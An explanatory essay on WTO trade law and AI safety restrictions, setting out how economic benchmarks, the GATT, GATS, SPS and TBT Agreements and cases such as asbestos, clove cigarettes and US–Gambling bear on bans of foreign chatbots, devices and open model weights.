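# Telling genuine AI safety restrictions apart from disguised protectionism

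## Safety rules, protectionism and the bargain in WTO law

A safety rule can reduce a real risk and also move business from foreign firms to local ones. Outsiders can read the rule and measure its effects, but they cannot observe why a government adopted it. Governments have argued over such rules for decades, mostly about food and manufactured goods, and they are now arguing over rules for artificial intelligence (AI).

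An AI safety restriction is a government measure that bans, limits or sets conditions on an AI model or service and cites safety or security as the reason. Disguised protectionism is a measure that a government defends on safety grounds but would not have adopted if the firms it burdens were its own. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the longest record of trying to tell genuine safety measures from disguised protectionism. It administers the main trade treaties among its more than 160 member governments and hears disputes under them.

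An old case about grain shows how hard it can be to tell a genuine safety rule from protectionism. The European Union planned a tighter limit on aflatoxin, a poison that moulds leave on crops. According to the World Bank's *Standards, Developing Countries, and the Global Trade System*, the limit was forecast at the time to prevent about 1.4 cancer deaths per billion people a year, or less than one a year in a population the size of the EU's. It also threatened a substantial share of developing countries' cereal exports to Europe. A government might sincerely want that much protection, but it might also have given no weight to foreign growers' losses.

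### An economic benchmark

Economists avoid having to judge a government's motive by asking how strict its rule would be if every firm affected were domestic. Fischer and Serra (1998), in *Standards and Protection*, modelled a country that sets a minimum standard for a product made by one domestic and one foreign firm. They called the government protectionist if it set a higher standard than it would have if both firms were domestic. When use of the product harmed third parties, and a standard therefore had a real purpose, the government in their model was always protectionist.

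An invented example shows why. A country is considering two rules for a risky product: a testing requirement and a ban on a design sold mostly by foreign firms. The figures are in millions of dollars a year, compared with having no rule.

| | Testing requirement | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | +60 | +80 |
| Consumers' loss (higher prices, less choice) | −20 | −50 |
| Domestic firms' gain | +5 | +30 |
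| Total for the country | 45 | 60 |
| Foreign firms' loss | −15 | −50 |
| Total if all firms were domestic | 30 | 10 |

A government that counts only its own residents and firms would choose the ban, which has a net benefit of 60 million, over testing, which has 45 million. If the foreign firms were its own, it would choose testing, with 30 million, over the ban, with 10 million. The ban does serve safety, since it prevents more harm than testing, and it is better than no rule whether or not foreign losses are counted. The protectionism is in the extra step from testing to a ban, which benefits the country only because another 35 million in losses falls abroad.

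Suppose the ban would avoid harm worth 110 instead of 80. The totals become 90 and 40, and the ban wins on both. Domestic firms gain the same amount as before, so their gain alone is little evidence of protectionism. With the other figures unchanged, the ban is protectionist if the harm it avoids is worth between 65 and 100. Above 100, a government that owned all the firms would also choose the ban. Below 65, even a government indifferent to foreigners would choose testing. Two honest analysts who disagree about the size of the harm can therefore disagree about whether the ban is protectionist, and estimates for many AI risks differ by far more than the figures in this example.

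Fischer and Serra's result is less general than it looks. Marette and Beghin (2007), in *Are Standards Always Protectionist?*, kept the benchmark but let the cost of making a product safe differ between foreign and domestic producers. In their model, a stricter standard raises the market price by a third of the two groups' combined added unit costs. If safety costs a domestic producer 1 per unit and a foreign producer 0.4, the price rises by about 0.47, so the foreign producer gains. As long as no producer leaves the market, a government that ignores foreign profits sets too strict a standard when foreign producers' safety costs exceed half the domestic level, and too lax a standard when they fall below it.

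A safety rule can be protectionist in effect even if the officials who wrote it sincerely believe the safety case for it. Sykes (2017), in *Regulatory Consistency Requirements in International Trade*, points out that a rule may survive domestic politics only because its costs fall on foreigners, who have no vote and little influence.

The same legal scholar had earlier proposed a narrower definition in *Regulatory Protectionism and the Law of International Trade* (Sykes, 1999). There, regulatory protectionism is a cost disadvantage that a rule imposes on foreign firms either by discriminating against them or in some other way that a genuine, non-protectionist objective does not require. If the country in the example truly wants the level of safety that only the ban delivers, and the ban applies to all firms alike, the rule is protectionist by Fischer and Serra's benchmark but not by Sykes's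 definition. WTO law is much closer to Sykes's definition.

### The bargain

WTO law permits a good deal of open protection. Governments may charge tariffs up to the ceilings they have negotiated and pay many kinds of subsidy. The treaties are much stricter about protection by regulation, which Sykes explains partly by waste. He imagines a rule that makes foreign suppliers pay someone to sit on a flagpole and cluck like a chicken for an hour for every unit they sell. The rule would raise consumer prices and benefit domestic firms as much as a tariff of the same size. But a tariff raises revenue for the government, whereas the rule wastes an hour of labour per unit. Pointless inspections and superfluous tests are wasteful in the same way, but less visibly.

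Tariff cuts also gave domestic industries a reason to seek protection through regulation, since governments had bound themselves to tariff ceilings. Negotiators foresaw this and wrote rules on domestic regulation into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), in force since 1948. The rules had to leave room for real safety measures, because no government would have signed away its power to protect its population.

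Over several decades of negotiation, the governments agreed that each of them may choose its level of protection, meaning how much risk it will accept, but must be able to justify the means it uses to achieve that level. The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* refers to the level of protection that "a Member determines to be appropriate". *Burden of Proof in Environmental Disputes in the WTO* (Horn and Mavroidis, 2009) traces the same principle through the case law. When Canada challenged a French ban on asbestos, for instance, the WTO's appeal court accepted that France wanted to halt asbestos-related health risks altogether, and it refused to make France adopt "controlled use", which would have let some of the risk continue.

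The deference has limits. As Horn and Mavroidis note, WTO tribunals accept a measure as necessary more readily when human life is at stake, and they struck down a Japanese measure against apple disease where the risk was negligible. Still, the bargain can allow some protectionist rules to survive. If the government in the table's example declares that it wants 80 million of harm avoided, and testing can deliver only 60 million, a tribunal will not tell it to accept 60 million. The treaties let governments choose their own level of protection, even when that choice fails the benchmark.

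Sykes argues that governments leave this gap because the officials who negotiate trade agreements would rather bargain over such rules directly than hand them to judges, who have no reliable way of working out which rules do enough good to justify the trade they restrict. Judges can more easily check whether a government has evidence for the risk, whether it holds local firms to the same rule, and whether a milder rule would have worked as well. A failure on any of these points is evidence that something other than safety shaped the measure. Prévost (2023), in *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World Trade Organization’s Agreement on the Application*, describes science in this role as a proxy for the politically awkward task of judging whether a government is protecting health or farmers.

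### The agreements

The tests are spread over several treaties. The GATT covers trade in goods. When governments founded the WTO in 1995, they kept the GATT and added other agreements, including the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), the Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement). The SPS Agreement covers food safety and animal and plant health. Governments negotiated it while the United States and Europe were fighting over hormone-treated beef. The TBT Agreement covers most other mandatory product rules, standards and testing procedures.

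| Provision | What a tribunal asks about a safety measure |
|---|---|
| GATT Article III | Does it treat imported goods less favourably than like domestic goods? |
| GATT Article XI | Does it ban imports or cap their quantity? |
| GATT Article XX | If it breaks another GATT rule, does it serve a listed aim such as protecting life or health, and does the government apply it without arbitrary discrimination or disguise? |
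| GATS | Does it discriminate among foreign suppliers, or break a promise to open that service sector, and if so does an exception excuse it? |
| SPS Agreement | Does it rest on scientific evidence and a risk assessment, and does the government treat comparable risks consistently? |
| TBT Agreement | Does it discriminate, or restrict trade more than a legitimate aim requires? |

The GATT provisions work in two steps. Article III entitles imports to "treatment no less favourable than that accorded to like products of national origin", in the wording of GATT's *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1986). Goods are "like", roughly, if buyers treat them as close substitutes, and treatment is less favourable if it shifts competitive opportunities towards domestic producers. A rule can therefore breach Article III even if the government has an excellent reason for it, and a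 ban at the border can breach Article XI because it amounts to a quota of zero. The government's reason is considered in the second step, under Article XX, which lists ten grounds for an exception. The article's opening paragraph, which trade lawyers call the chapeau, rules out any measure applied as "a disguised restriction on international trade".

The SPS and TBT Agreements changed this structure, as Sykes explains. Under Article XX, necessity matters only once someone has shown a breach of another GATT rule. Under the newer agreements, an unnecessary measure is itself a breach, even if it does not discriminate. The TBT Agreement has no list of exceptions comparable to Article XX, so a tribunal considers the government's reasons when deciding whether the measure treats imports less favourably.

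The agreements also differ in how much scientific evidence they require. In a 1998 introduction reprinted in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), WTO staff warned that the technical complexity of a health restriction makes it an especially deceptive barrier and a hard one to challenge. The SPS Agreement addresses this concern by placing a firm duty on governments to produce scientific evidence. Under the TBT Agreement, a government may also regulate for national security or to prevent deceptive practices, and it may depart from an international standard for technological or geographical reasons.

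### How a dispute runs, and who must prove what

Only governments can bring a WTO case. A company that a foreign safety rule has shut out must persuade its own government to complain.

The complaining government first asks for consultations. If these produce no settlement within 60 days, it may request a panel, the first-instance tribunal, which hears evidence and can call on outside experts. Only about 130 of some 332 cases filed by July 2005 had gone through the full panel process. Either side may appeal on points of law, though not on the facts, to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. The tribunals must apply the treaties as written, and their rulings may not "add to or diminish" members' rights and obligations, as training material from the WTO Chairs Programme (2024) puts it.

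If the complainant wins, the losing government is supposed to withdraw the measure or bring it into line. The WTO's dispute rules, which the Australian Parliament's *Australia and the World Trade Organisation* reproduces, allow compensation only until that happens. As a last resort, the winner can retaliate with the WTO's authorisation by suspending trade concessions it had granted the loser, which typically means raising tariffs on the loser's goods. A government that cares enough about its rule can keep it and accept the tariffs.

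The treaties do not specify who must prove what, so the tribunals developed the rules. The leading case concerned American limits on imports of woven wool shirts from India. In its 1997 ruling, the WTO Appellate Body held that whoever asserts a claim or a defence must prove it, because no court could function if a bare assertion counted as proof. A party that brings enough evidence to raise a presumption in its favour shifts the burden to its opponent, which loses if it cannot rebut the presumption. The amount of evidence needed varies from case to case.

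This rule and the structure of the agreements determine who loses when the evidence is weak. If a government bans a foreign product as dangerous, the complainant in a GATT case only has to show that the ban exists or that it disadvantages imports. The government must then prove that the ban was necessary, because Article XX is a defence. In an SPS or TBT case, the complainant must first make the case that the measure lacks a scientific basis or restricts trade more than it needs to. Uncertainty about the risk therefore hurts the regulator under the GATT and the complainant under the newer agreements, at least at first. Horn and Mavroidis think the tribunals have demanded the wrong amount of proof in some GATT cases and sometimes placed the burden on the wrong party in SPS and TBT cases.

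They also stress that the system exists to decide whether a complainant's claim is valid under the treaties, not to discover the truth. A panel can find that a measure fails a test without establishing what the minister intended.

### What an AI provider sells

The disputes over beef and asbestos concerned physical goods, whereas an AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. A developer produces these numbers by training the model on data, and software uses them to turn a question or instruction into an answer. Providers offer models in two main ways.

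With hosted access, the weights stay on computers the provider controls, often in another country. Customers send requests over the internet, through an app or a programming interface, so users' data may end up abroad. The provider sees the requests unless it has arranged not to, and it can refuse dangerous ones, change the model or cut a customer off at any time.

With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can run the model on their own machines without sending the developer anything. They can also modify it, including by training away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. A local cloud company can combine the two forms by downloading a foreign open-weight model and selling hosted access to it. The service and the data are then domestic, and only the weights come from abroad.

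A restriction can apply at any of these points. A government can block a foreign app, bar its own officials from using a model, or require user data to stay in the country. It can also make release conditional on a safety evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Open weights are harder to restrict because the file may already be on thousands of computers, so a government would have to target the companies that distribute or host the model, or the people who use it.

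The benchmark also applies differently to hosted services and open-weight models. Blocking a hosted service takes paying customers from the foreign provider, and domestic rivals may gain them, much as in the table. Banning an open-weight model that its developer gives away may cost that developer little direct revenue. The larger loss can fall on domestic businesses that built products on the free model and must now pay for another, while domestic developers of competing models gain. The ban is then partly a choice between two groups of domestic firms, and the foreign firms' loss, which is the difference between the two totals in the table, may be close to zero.

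## Which trade rules reach an AI restriction

A government that wants to keep a foreign AI model off its market can block the device that contains the model, the online service that runs it, or the file of weights. WTO law treats these bans differently, even though they may serve the same purpose and hurt the same firm. If the government blocks a device, a country challenging the ban can rely on the GATT, whose main rules cover every kind of good. If it blocks an online service, the challenger usually has to show first that the government promised to open that type of service to foreigners. If the government made no such promise, it may never have to show that its safety concern is real.

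### Why the SPS Agreement's scientific test does not apply

The SPS Agreement has the most demanding evidence test, but it covers few risks. Annex A limits it to measures against pests and diseases that threaten animals or plants; harmful substances and organisms in food, drink or animal feed; diseases that people catch from animals, plants or products made from them; and other damage by pests. An AI model that leaks personal data, writes malicious software or gives bad legal advice poses none of these risks.

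The AI restriction closest to being covered by the SPS Agreement might be one on a model that could help someone engineer a crop disease. Annex A mentions the spread of disease-causing organisms. But the agreement defines a risk assessment as an estimate of how likely a pest or disease is to enter or spread, or of the harm that something in food could do, and that definition would be very hard to apply to a computer file that gives advice. The agreement would cover a government's refusal to import meat because an AI system had inspected it, since Annex A includes inspection procedures, but the restricted product would be the meat.

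Under current law, no AI safety restriction has to pass the SPS test. Analysts can use the test as a model of good evidence, but a complainant cannot enforce it. The TBT Agreement requires less. It lists scientific and technical information, processing technology and a product's intended use among the factors relevant to assessing a risk, but it does not separately require governments to base a rule on a risk assessment.

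### AI inside a product

An annex to the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* defines a technical regulation as a document that "lays down product characteristics or their related processes and production methods" and with which compliance is mandatory. The annex excludes services. The Appellate Body turned the definition into a three-part test. The measure must concern an identifiable product, lay down characteristics of that product, and make compliance mandatory. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) applies this test to AI.

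A rule that every new car's driver-assistance software must detect pedestrians at night passes all three parts. The car is the product, the detection ability is one of its characteristics, and no one may sell the car without it. The characteristic counts even though it comes from software, because the software crosses the border inside the car. The same reasoning applies to rules on what a talking toy may record or how accurate the diagnostic software in a hospital scanner must be. Much of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, works this way, since it places extra duties on AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery, toys and medical devices.

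It is harder to tell whether the TBT Agreement covers rules about how a developer builds a model. A government might require records of the training data, or a management system for tracking risks. These are processes, and the agreement covers processes only if they relate to a product's characteristics. In a dispute over seal products, the Appellate Body required a sufficient connection between the two but declined to say what counts as sufficient. Da Fonseca Azevedo doubts that rules on privacy, opacity or human rights always concern the technical characteristics of an AI system. A more recent panel in a dispute over palm oil read "characteristics" more broadly, holding that a product's quality can count as one.

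A ban on one named company's model would probably fail the second part of the test. The ban identifies the product by its maker and sets no requirements for the product itself, so the company could not comply by changing the model.

Governments already notify AI measures under the TBT Agreement, although tribunals have not settled these points. WTO members must notify one another of many draft technical regulations. Da Fonseca Azevedo estimates that they had notified around 500 measures on digital products by July 2024. Members had raised formal concerns about 51 of them. The EU notified its draft AI Act, which also covers AI outside physical products. Kenya notified a code of practice for AI applications, listing it under the customs heading for electrical machinery. These filings are weak evidence that the TBT Agreement applies, because a government loses nothing by notifying a measure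 that turns out to fall outside it.

### Online access and the promises governments made

When someone in Brazil sends a question to a chatbot on a computer in California, the provider is supplying a service rather than a good, so the GATS applies. *Between a rock and a hard place*, an article on South African telecommunications, lists the four ways of supplying a service, or modes, that the GATS recognises: cross-border supply, consumption abroad, commercial presence in the consuming country and the presence of natural persons. Answering the Brazilian's question is cross-border supply, or mode 1. If the provider opens a subsidiary in São Paulo and serves customers from there, it uses mode 3, commercial presence. An engineer who flies in to install a system uses mode 4.

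The modes matter because governments made separate promises for each one. Each WTO member has a schedule of the service sectors it has opened. For each sector and mode, the schedule lists the member's limits on market access and on national treatment, which is the duty to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones. "None" means the member keeps no limits and so has made a full commitment, while "Unbound" means it has promised nothing. A country might have opened a sector to foreign firms with a local office while promising nothing to firms that serve it over the internet.

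A government may not treat one foreign country's service suppliers worse than another's, even in a sector it has not opened, unless it listed an exemption in advance. A ban on chatbots from a single country can therefore be challenged even if the government imposing it has made no commitments in its schedule.

No schedule mentions AI, but a claim can still succeed. China argued that its commitment on sound recordings did not cover electronic distribution, but the Appellate Body read the commitment as covering newer technology. Finding the right sector is harder. Many members based their schedules on a 1991 United Nations classification, which has entries for data processing and database services. At least 77 countries made commitments on data processing, so a provider of hosted models would want its service classified as data processing.

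That argument is weaker for a specialised model. An app that examines a photograph of a mole for signs of cancer processes data, but it is also a medical service, and the more specific description takes precedence under the classification. A country that opened data processing but not health care could probably block the app without breaking a promise. If the country had also opened medical diagnosis, it would find it hard to insist that a foreign clinic use only domestic AI, because the commitment would then be worth little.

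A general chatbot drafts contracts, translates, teaches and answers medical questions for the same subscriber. "Data processing" may describe the whole service better than any single use does, but a government could argue that its commitment on data processing doesn't cover legal or medical advice. No ruling settles this, and a government with commitments in only some service sectors can exploit the uncertainty.

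### What US–Gambling decided

The nearest precedent for a ban on a foreign chatbot is a dispute about online betting. Antigua and Barbuda, which had an internet gambling industry, challenged three American federal laws that together prohibited remote gambling. The United States answered that it had never agreed to open gambling to foreigners. Its schedule of trade commitments covered a group of recreational services but excluded "sporting" ones, which it said included betting. In 2005 the WTO Appellate Body rejected that reading. It found that the commitment included gambling and that the United States had listed "None" under limits on cross-border supply, meaning it had reserved no right to restrict it.

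The next question was whether a ban breaks a market-access promise. Article XVI of the GATS forbids members to limit the number of suppliers in a sector they have opened through numerical quotas, monopolies and similar devices. The United States pointed out that its laws contained no number and did not look like a quota. It added that other GATS rules, including national treatment, would still apply to an abusive ban.

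The Appellate Body held that a prohibition amounts to a quota of zero, because zero is a quantity and because the treaty's definitions of a monopoly and an exclusive supplier cover arrangements that have the same effect without the formal label. It also relied on 1993 guidelines for governments drafting their schedules, which gave a nationality requirement for suppliers as an example of something "equivalent to zero quota". The ruling left in place the panel's finding that blocking even one means of cross-border delivery is enough for a breach. On that view, a government with a full commitment could not defend blocking a chatbot's website by pointing out that customers can still reach the model another way.

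The GATS has exceptions much like those in GATT Article XX, so the breach alone did not decide the case. According to the WTO's published findings, the United States showed that its laws were necessary to protect public morals or public order, but lost because of how it treated remote betting on horse races.

Under the ruling, Antigua did not need to prove discrimination to establish a breach of Article XVI. A ban on every chatbot of a certain type, domestic and foreign alike, would therefore break a full commitment, and the government would have to justify it. Irwin and Weiler (2008), in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services (DS 285)*, observe that a similar measure on goods would have come under GATT Article III, where the complainant has to show that imports fare worse. The GATS is stricter than the GATT here, but only in the sectors that a government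 chose to open.

Many lawyers think the Appellate Body went too far. *A Gambling Paradox*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, reports wide criticism of the ruling and argues that a ban that applies regardless of origin is not a quota under Article XVI. Other critics would treat the ban as ordinary domestic regulation, a rule about how anyone may supply gambling. The government would then have to avoid discrimination and excessive burdens, but the prohibition alone would not be a breach.

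The dispute matters for the design of AI rules because conditions based on quality are treated more leniently than numerical limits. According to a commentary on the case, *United States Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, Article XVI, the market-access rule, covers a licence that depends on a number but not one that depends on the quality of the service or the supplier's ability. The rule would therefore not cover a requirement that every hosted model pass a safety evaluation, but it would cover a flat ban. A government could try to exploit this difference by writing an evaluation that no foreign model passes, and the dispute would then be over whether the evaluation measures quality.

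### Weights that anyone can download

Lawyers were arguing over downloads well before open-weight models existed. In *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, Sekine draws on an earlier classification of digital trade that calls music an e-product, because a seller can ship it on a disc or send it as a file. It has a separate category for 3D printing, where a design file crosses the border and a machine at the other end makes the object. Model weights resemble e-products because a developer could mail them on a hard drive, and they resemble 3D printing files because they produce nothing until a local computer runs them.

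Weights could count as a good, because the buyer gets a complete, durable thing and no longer depends on the developer, or as a service, because nothing physical arrives and no customs officer inspects it. Sekine finds no settled answer, but notes that the EU sides with the countries that would apply the GATS even to services that a supplier could also deliver in tangible form. Da Fonseca Azevedo adds a third possibility, that AI is intellectual property. The WTO's intellectual property agreement protects owners against copying but gives them no right to sell in a foreign market.

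Suppose a government forbids its cloud companies to host model weights from a certain country. If weights are goods, Article III of the GATT applies, because it covers domestic rules on the sale, distribution and use of imported goods. The complainant would not need to check any schedule of commitments. If the government instead required all weights to have certain characteristics, the TBT Agreement could also apply.

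If weights are a service, the claim is much weaker. The cloud company is domestic, and the GATS does not protect a firm from its own government. The foreign developer would have to show that publishing a file supplies a service in a sector the country opened, even though it may charge nothing and may not know who downloaded the file. A tribunal could therefore decide the case on the legal category before examining whether the weights are dangerous.

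### Exports and government purchasing

The tests were designed mainly for cases where a government keeps foreign products out, but a government can also order its own AI companies to cut off users abroad. GATT Article XI forbids export bans as well as import bans, so it could apply to an order against sending model weights abroad if weights are goods. The GATS does little to restrict an order to end hosted access, because its commitments protect foreign suppliers, not foreign customers.

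Such an order is also hard to describe as disguised protectionism, because the firms that lose sales are domestic. Other domestic firms may still benefit, because they keep a tool that their foreign competitors have lost, but a complainant would have to show that the order helped them in a different market.

The TBT Agreement does not cover the specifications that public bodies write for their own needs. It leaves those to the Agreement on Government Procurement, which binds only the members that signed it and only for the purchases they listed. The main non-discrimination rules of the GATT and GATS have similar exceptions for government purchasing. A government can therefore refuse to buy a foreign chatbot for its ministries with little risk of a WTO case. If it also forbids private contractors to use the chatbot in their other work, it is regulating the market and can rely less easily on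 these exceptions.

The table applies these distinctions to four measures, before any exception comes into play.

| Measure | Rules most likely to apply | What the complainant must establish first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rule for AI in medical devices | TBT Agreement, GATT Article III | That the rule lays down characteristics of the device |
| Ban on a foreign chatbot | GATS | That the country opened the relevant sector to cross-border supply, or that it favours another foreign country's suppliers |
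| Ban on hosting foreign weights | GATT Article III if weights are goods, GATS if they are a service | What weights are |
| Order cutting off foreign users | GATT Article XI for weights, if they are goods; little for hosted access | That something counting as a good was leaving the country |

### Whether the existing rules are enough

Scholars disagree about what to do with treaties that fit AI this unevenly. Sekine concludes that a tribunal could find the EU AI Act consistent with WTO law. However, the Act may breach a market-access commitment, in which case the EU would have to rely on an exception and prove that each restriction is necessary. Sekine considers this all-or-nothing method a poor way to assess AI rules and would prefer that governments write new rules in smaller trade and digital agreements, where a few countries can settle details and revise them as the technology changes.

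Da Fonseca Azevedo would start with the existing rules because she sees no political will for a new agreement on AI at the WTO, which decides by consensus among 166 members. Governments can already use the WTO's Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) committee to question one another's drafts before they become law. She concedes that the discussions are shallow and that governments often settle their differences privately, without publishing the result.

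Her point about political will is hard to dispute, since the electronic commerce text that negotiators for about 90 members settled in July 2024 has no rules on AI. But the TBT Agreement works best for AI inside physical products, and bans on chatbots and model weights raise harder questions. Sekine's alternative does not yet fill that gap either. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore was the first to deal expressly with AI regulation, but its parties undertake only to "endeavour" to promote frameworks for trusted and safe AI, which would give a complainant little to enforce against a ban.

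## Discrimination by origin and signs of disguise

Few rules that favour domestic firms mention nationality. A law may instead ban a flavour, a fishing method or a software feature that comes mostly from abroad. Trade lawyers call this de facto discrimination, and WTO tribunals look for it in up to three steps. They ask whether the foreign and domestic products are "like" products, and then whether the foreign group fares worse under the rule. Under the TBT Agreement, they also ask whether that harm stems only from a legitimate regulatory distinction, meaning one that the rule's aim explains and that the government applies even-handedly.

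### When a danger makes products unlike

A government can ban one product and allow another without discriminating if the two are not "like" products. Canada, which exported asbestos, argued that France's asbestos ban discriminated because France still allowed substitute fibres made of cellulose, glass and a plastic called PVA. The panel found the fibres like because manufacturers could use either in a few applications. It refused to consider cancer at this step because it thought this would make the GATT's health exception almost redundant.

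In 2001 the WTO Appellate Body reversed that finding. Tribunals compare products by their physical properties, uses, customs classification and appeal to consumers. The Appellate Body treated asbestos's ability to cause cancer as a defining physical property. It also expected the danger to affect demand, because the buyers were manufacturers who had to worry about lawsuits and customers refusing the finished product. Canada therefore needed strong evidence that the fibres competed despite their differences. It offered no evidence of buyers' preferences, arguing that the ban had already distorted the market. The Appellate Body replied that Canada could have used evidence of suppressed demand or of sales in other countries, and held that Canada had not proved the fibres were "like" products.

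One of the three judges wanted to go further and rule that the fibres were not "like" products, regardless of the market evidence. This judge could not imagine economic evidence that would outweigh the "undisputed deadly nature" of asbestos, but added that not every health risk would justify the same conclusion.

The majority gave weight to a danger partly because buyers react to it, which makes its reasoning harder to apply to AI. Suppose a foreign chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent and its domestic rival will not. Most of the people at risk are not subscribers, and some subscribers may prefer a chatbot that refuses less. The two services compete closely for customers, so to distinguish them the government would have to rely on the difference in their properties, which a safety evaluation could document. But few AI evaluations have scientific backing comparable to that in the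 asbestos case, where international bodies had recognised the fibre as a carcinogen since 1977.

### Why the United States lost over clove cigarettes

The Appellate Body set out the TBT Agreement's third step in 2012, in a dispute between Indonesia and the United States. A 2009 American law banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove, strawberry and chocolate to reduce smoking among young people, but left menthol on sale. Clove cigarettes, mostly from Indonesia, made up about 0.1% of the American market, while menthol cigarettes, nearly all of them American, made up about a quarter.

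The panel had judged likeness in light of the law's health aim. Tobacco Control Laws' *Indonesia v. United States* explains that the Appellate Body instead based likeness on the competitive relationship between products, so a health concern matters at this step only if it affects that relationship. The Appellate Body still found that clove and menthol cigarettes were like products. According to ASIL's *The WTO Appellate Body Outlaws Discrimination in U.S. Flavored Cigarette Ban*, it relied on the panel's finding that young people see the two as similar for starting to smoke.

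At the second step, a tribunal compares all the like imports from the complaining country with all the like domestic products. *Questions on Impact of Cloves on GATT National Treatment* (2012) points out that a rule doesn't discriminate merely because one foreign product fares worse than one domestic product. In the clove case, the imports were mostly clove cigarettes, which the law banned, and the domestic products included all the menthol cigarettes, which it allowed.

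The case therefore depended on whether the aim of reducing youth smoking could explain why clove cigarettes were banned and menthol ones were not. *The Cloves AB Report* (2012) reproduces the central passage, where the Appellate Body observed that flavouring attracts young people by masking the harshness of tobacco. Menthol does that too. The United States replied that a menthol ban would leave millions of smokers in withdrawal and create a black market. The Appellate Body was not persuaded, because smokers are addicted to nicotine and could still buy ordinary cigarettes.

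The panel had also looked at who bore the costs. The United States had explained that banning menthol would have been costly, but the panel concluded that the law put costs on Indonesian producers and none on American ones (*The U.S. – Clove Cigarettes Panel Report*, 2011, excerpt). This reasoning resembles the economists' benchmark of what a government would do if all the firms were its own. That benchmark might have favoured the United States, though, because a government in that position might still have hesitated to ban a product that a quarter of the market used. The two governments settled in 2014 with the menthol exemption still in place.

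Trade lawyers immediately argued about the ruling. Howse (2012), in *More from Rob Howse on the Clove Cigarettes Case*, defended the third step as a way to balance governments' right to regulate against the aim of avoiding trade restrictions. Without it, any health rule that happened to burden imports more than domestic products would breach the TBT Agreement, which has no general list of exceptions.

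An AI regulator could easily repeat the American mistake. For example, to protect teenagers, a country might ban chatbots that pose as romantic partners but exempt those that already have more than ten million users. If all the exempt services were domestic, the government would have to explain why having that many users makes them safer for teenagers.

Unequal rules can still be lawful if the inequality matches differences in risk. The United States refused the "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught by chasing dolphins and netting the fish beneath them, a method Mexican boats used in the eastern tropical Pacific. In 2012 the Appellate Body accepted that this method was especially harmful, but ruled against the United States because the label rules did too little about dolphin deaths from other methods in other oceans. The United States tightened the rules twice, and in 2018 the Appellate Body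 found that their strictness matched the risks in each fishery. A government could likewise demand more testing of some AI models than of others if the extra tests matched measured differences in risk. SPS Article 5.5 makes a related comparison for food and disease risks.

### The chapeau and the reasons for exemptions

The GATT has no third step of this kind. A tribunal applying Article III does not ask whether something other than foreign origin explains the harm to imports, so a government with a good reason for its measure must rely on Article XX or, for services, GATS Article XIV. If the measure qualifies for a listed exception, the tribunal then applies the chapeau, which forbids "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries where the same conditions prevail, as well as disguised restrictions. Here, tribunals have looked closely at exemptions and at how officials apply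 the rule.

Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are used tyres with new tread. They wear out sooner than new ones, and waste tyres collect water where dengue-carrying mosquitoes can breed. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect health. But Brazil had exempted its partners in MERCOSUR, a South American trade bloc, after Uruguay won a case against the ban before one of the bloc's tribunals. The WTO panel excused the exemption because Brazil was complying with a ruling and few tyres came in under it. In 2007 the Appellate Body rejected both reasons. Brazil's reason for discriminating had nothing to do with health, and the exemption worked against health because Uruguayan tyres pose the same dengue risk as European ones.

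An American ban on shrimp imports failed a WTO challenge in 1998 because of how officials applied it. The law barred shrimp from countries that did not require trawlers to protect sea turtles, mainly by fitting an escape hatch in their nets. Officials in effect required other governments to copy the American programme, and they rejected shrimp caught with the hatch if the country was not certified. They had also negotiated seriously over turtle protection with countries in the Americas but not with the Asian complainants. The United States then agreed to accept programmes that were comparably effective and opened talks with the complainants. When Malaysia challenged the ban again, the Appellate Body upheld it in 2001.

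The European Union's ban on seal products exempted products from traditional Inuit hunts. Almost everything from Greenland qualified, while most Canadian and Norwegian products, which came from commercial hunts, did not. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that the EU was responding to moral concern about cruelty to seals, but the EU could not show how the exemption fitted that concern, because Inuit hunts can cause seals the same pain. The exemption was also vague enough for some commercial hunts to qualify, and the EU had done less to help Canadian Inuit use it than to help Greenlanders do so.

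In the online betting dispute, the United States said it banned remote gambling by everyone, but its Interstate Horseracing Act appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. The United States could not show that its prohibitions also applied to those companies, so its defence under the GATS failed in that respect.

The tribunal did not have to find in any of these disputes that the government meant to protect its industry. Brazil was obeying a court, and the EU wanted to spare indigenous communities. These were respectable reasons, but not reasons of health or animal welfare. A government can therefore fail the chapeau without having a protectionist motive, and a failure is better evidence of a badly explained exemption than of disguised protectionism.

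### Inferring purpose from design

Tribunals have tried to avoid judging what legislators privately wanted. In a 1996 dispute over Japanese liquor taxes, the Appellate Body said that a panel need not sort through legislators' many reasons and could discern protection from the "design, the architecture, and the revealing structure" of a measure.

A dispute over Chilean liquor taxes is an example. Chile taxed spirits at 27% of their value if they contained up to 35% alcohol and at 47% if they contained more than 39%, with the rate rising steeply in between. About three-quarters of domestic production fell in the lowest bracket, and about 95% of competing imports fell in the highest. Chile said the tax had other aims, including raising revenue and discouraging drinking, but could not explain why they required such a steep rise between those strengths. In its 1999 ruling, the Appellate Body said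 that officials' subjective intentions were inaccessible but that the purposes visible in the measure were highly relevant. Official statements can still matter. In a 1997 case about magazines, the Appellate Body quoted Canadian government statements about protecting the domestic industry.

Scholars disagree about how openly judges should consider a measure's purpose. Panels in the early 1990s asked whether a regulatory distinction had both the aim and the effect of protecting domestic producers, but the Appellate Body abandoned that approach in the Japanese case. Hudec (1998), in *GATT/WTO Constraints on National Regulation*, regretted the change. He argued that if judges ignore purpose when they decide whether products are "like", many innocent rules will breach the GATT and depend on the short list of exceptions in Article XX. He expected judges to keep following their sense of a measure's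 purpose without admitting it.

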